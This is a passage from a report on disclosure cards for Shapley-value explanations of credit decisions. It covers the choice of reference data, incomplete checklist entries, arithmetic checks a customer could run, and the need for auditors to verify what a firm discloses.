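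One worked example covers a credit-risk model with 14 features, explained with marginal Shapley values and 1,000 reference rows from the training data. It lists the 0.71 correlation between income and the debt-to-income ratio as a known weakness, so readers can see that some composite inputs may be unrealistic.

The example also shows how easy it is to fill in a checklist incompletely. Its entry for approximation is "exact computation; no sampling error". The algorithm is exact for the 1,000 rows, but those rows are a sample of the training data, so another sample could give different attributions. The item on evidence requires one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, but the example gives only faithfulness. An author who passes 1,000 rows to SHAP's main interface as a plain table might also unknowingly report 1,000 references when the software used 100.

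### What disclosure can do for the recipient

The refused phone customer from the start of this report has ten attributions but no access to the scoring model, so couldn't recompute them even with a card. But if the card showed that the firm had compared the customer with all its applicants, the customer would know that the attributions don't measure the difference from an accepted applicant, and could ask for a comparison with one instead.

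The customer could also check the arithmetic if the card included the reference prediction, which neither proposal lists as a separate entry. The attributions plus the reference prediction should equal the customer's score when all are on the same scale. This check can catch some mistakes, such as a missing feature or a mixture of log odds and probabilities, but not a poorly chosen reference, since the numbers add up whichever reference is used.

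Whoever picks the background can influence how important a sensitive feature looks. A card records that choice, but the customer cannot confirm that the firm filled it in truthfully or had a good reason for choosing that background. A regulator, a court's expert or an independent auditor with access to the model and the data could repeat the calculation and try other backgrounds. Much of the card's benefit to the customer may therefore depend on someone else being able to check it.

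The Court of Justice's ruling in the Austrian case requires that the customer be able to understand how the firm used the data, and "distributional assumption" would mean little to most people. Pliatsika calls the card a starting point and asks for versions suited to readers with different technical knowledge. One plain sentence could cover the most important entry: "We calculated these numbers by comparing you with everyone who applied last year." Neither proposal includes evidence from recipients, so it remains unclear how much they would understand or use.

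A card for a single explanation also doesn't show how much the attributions depend on the reference. A lender could show this by giving the attributions for two comparison groups side by side. The LendingClub borrower would then see that the debt ratio matters in the comparison with accepted applicants but not in the comparison with all applicants.
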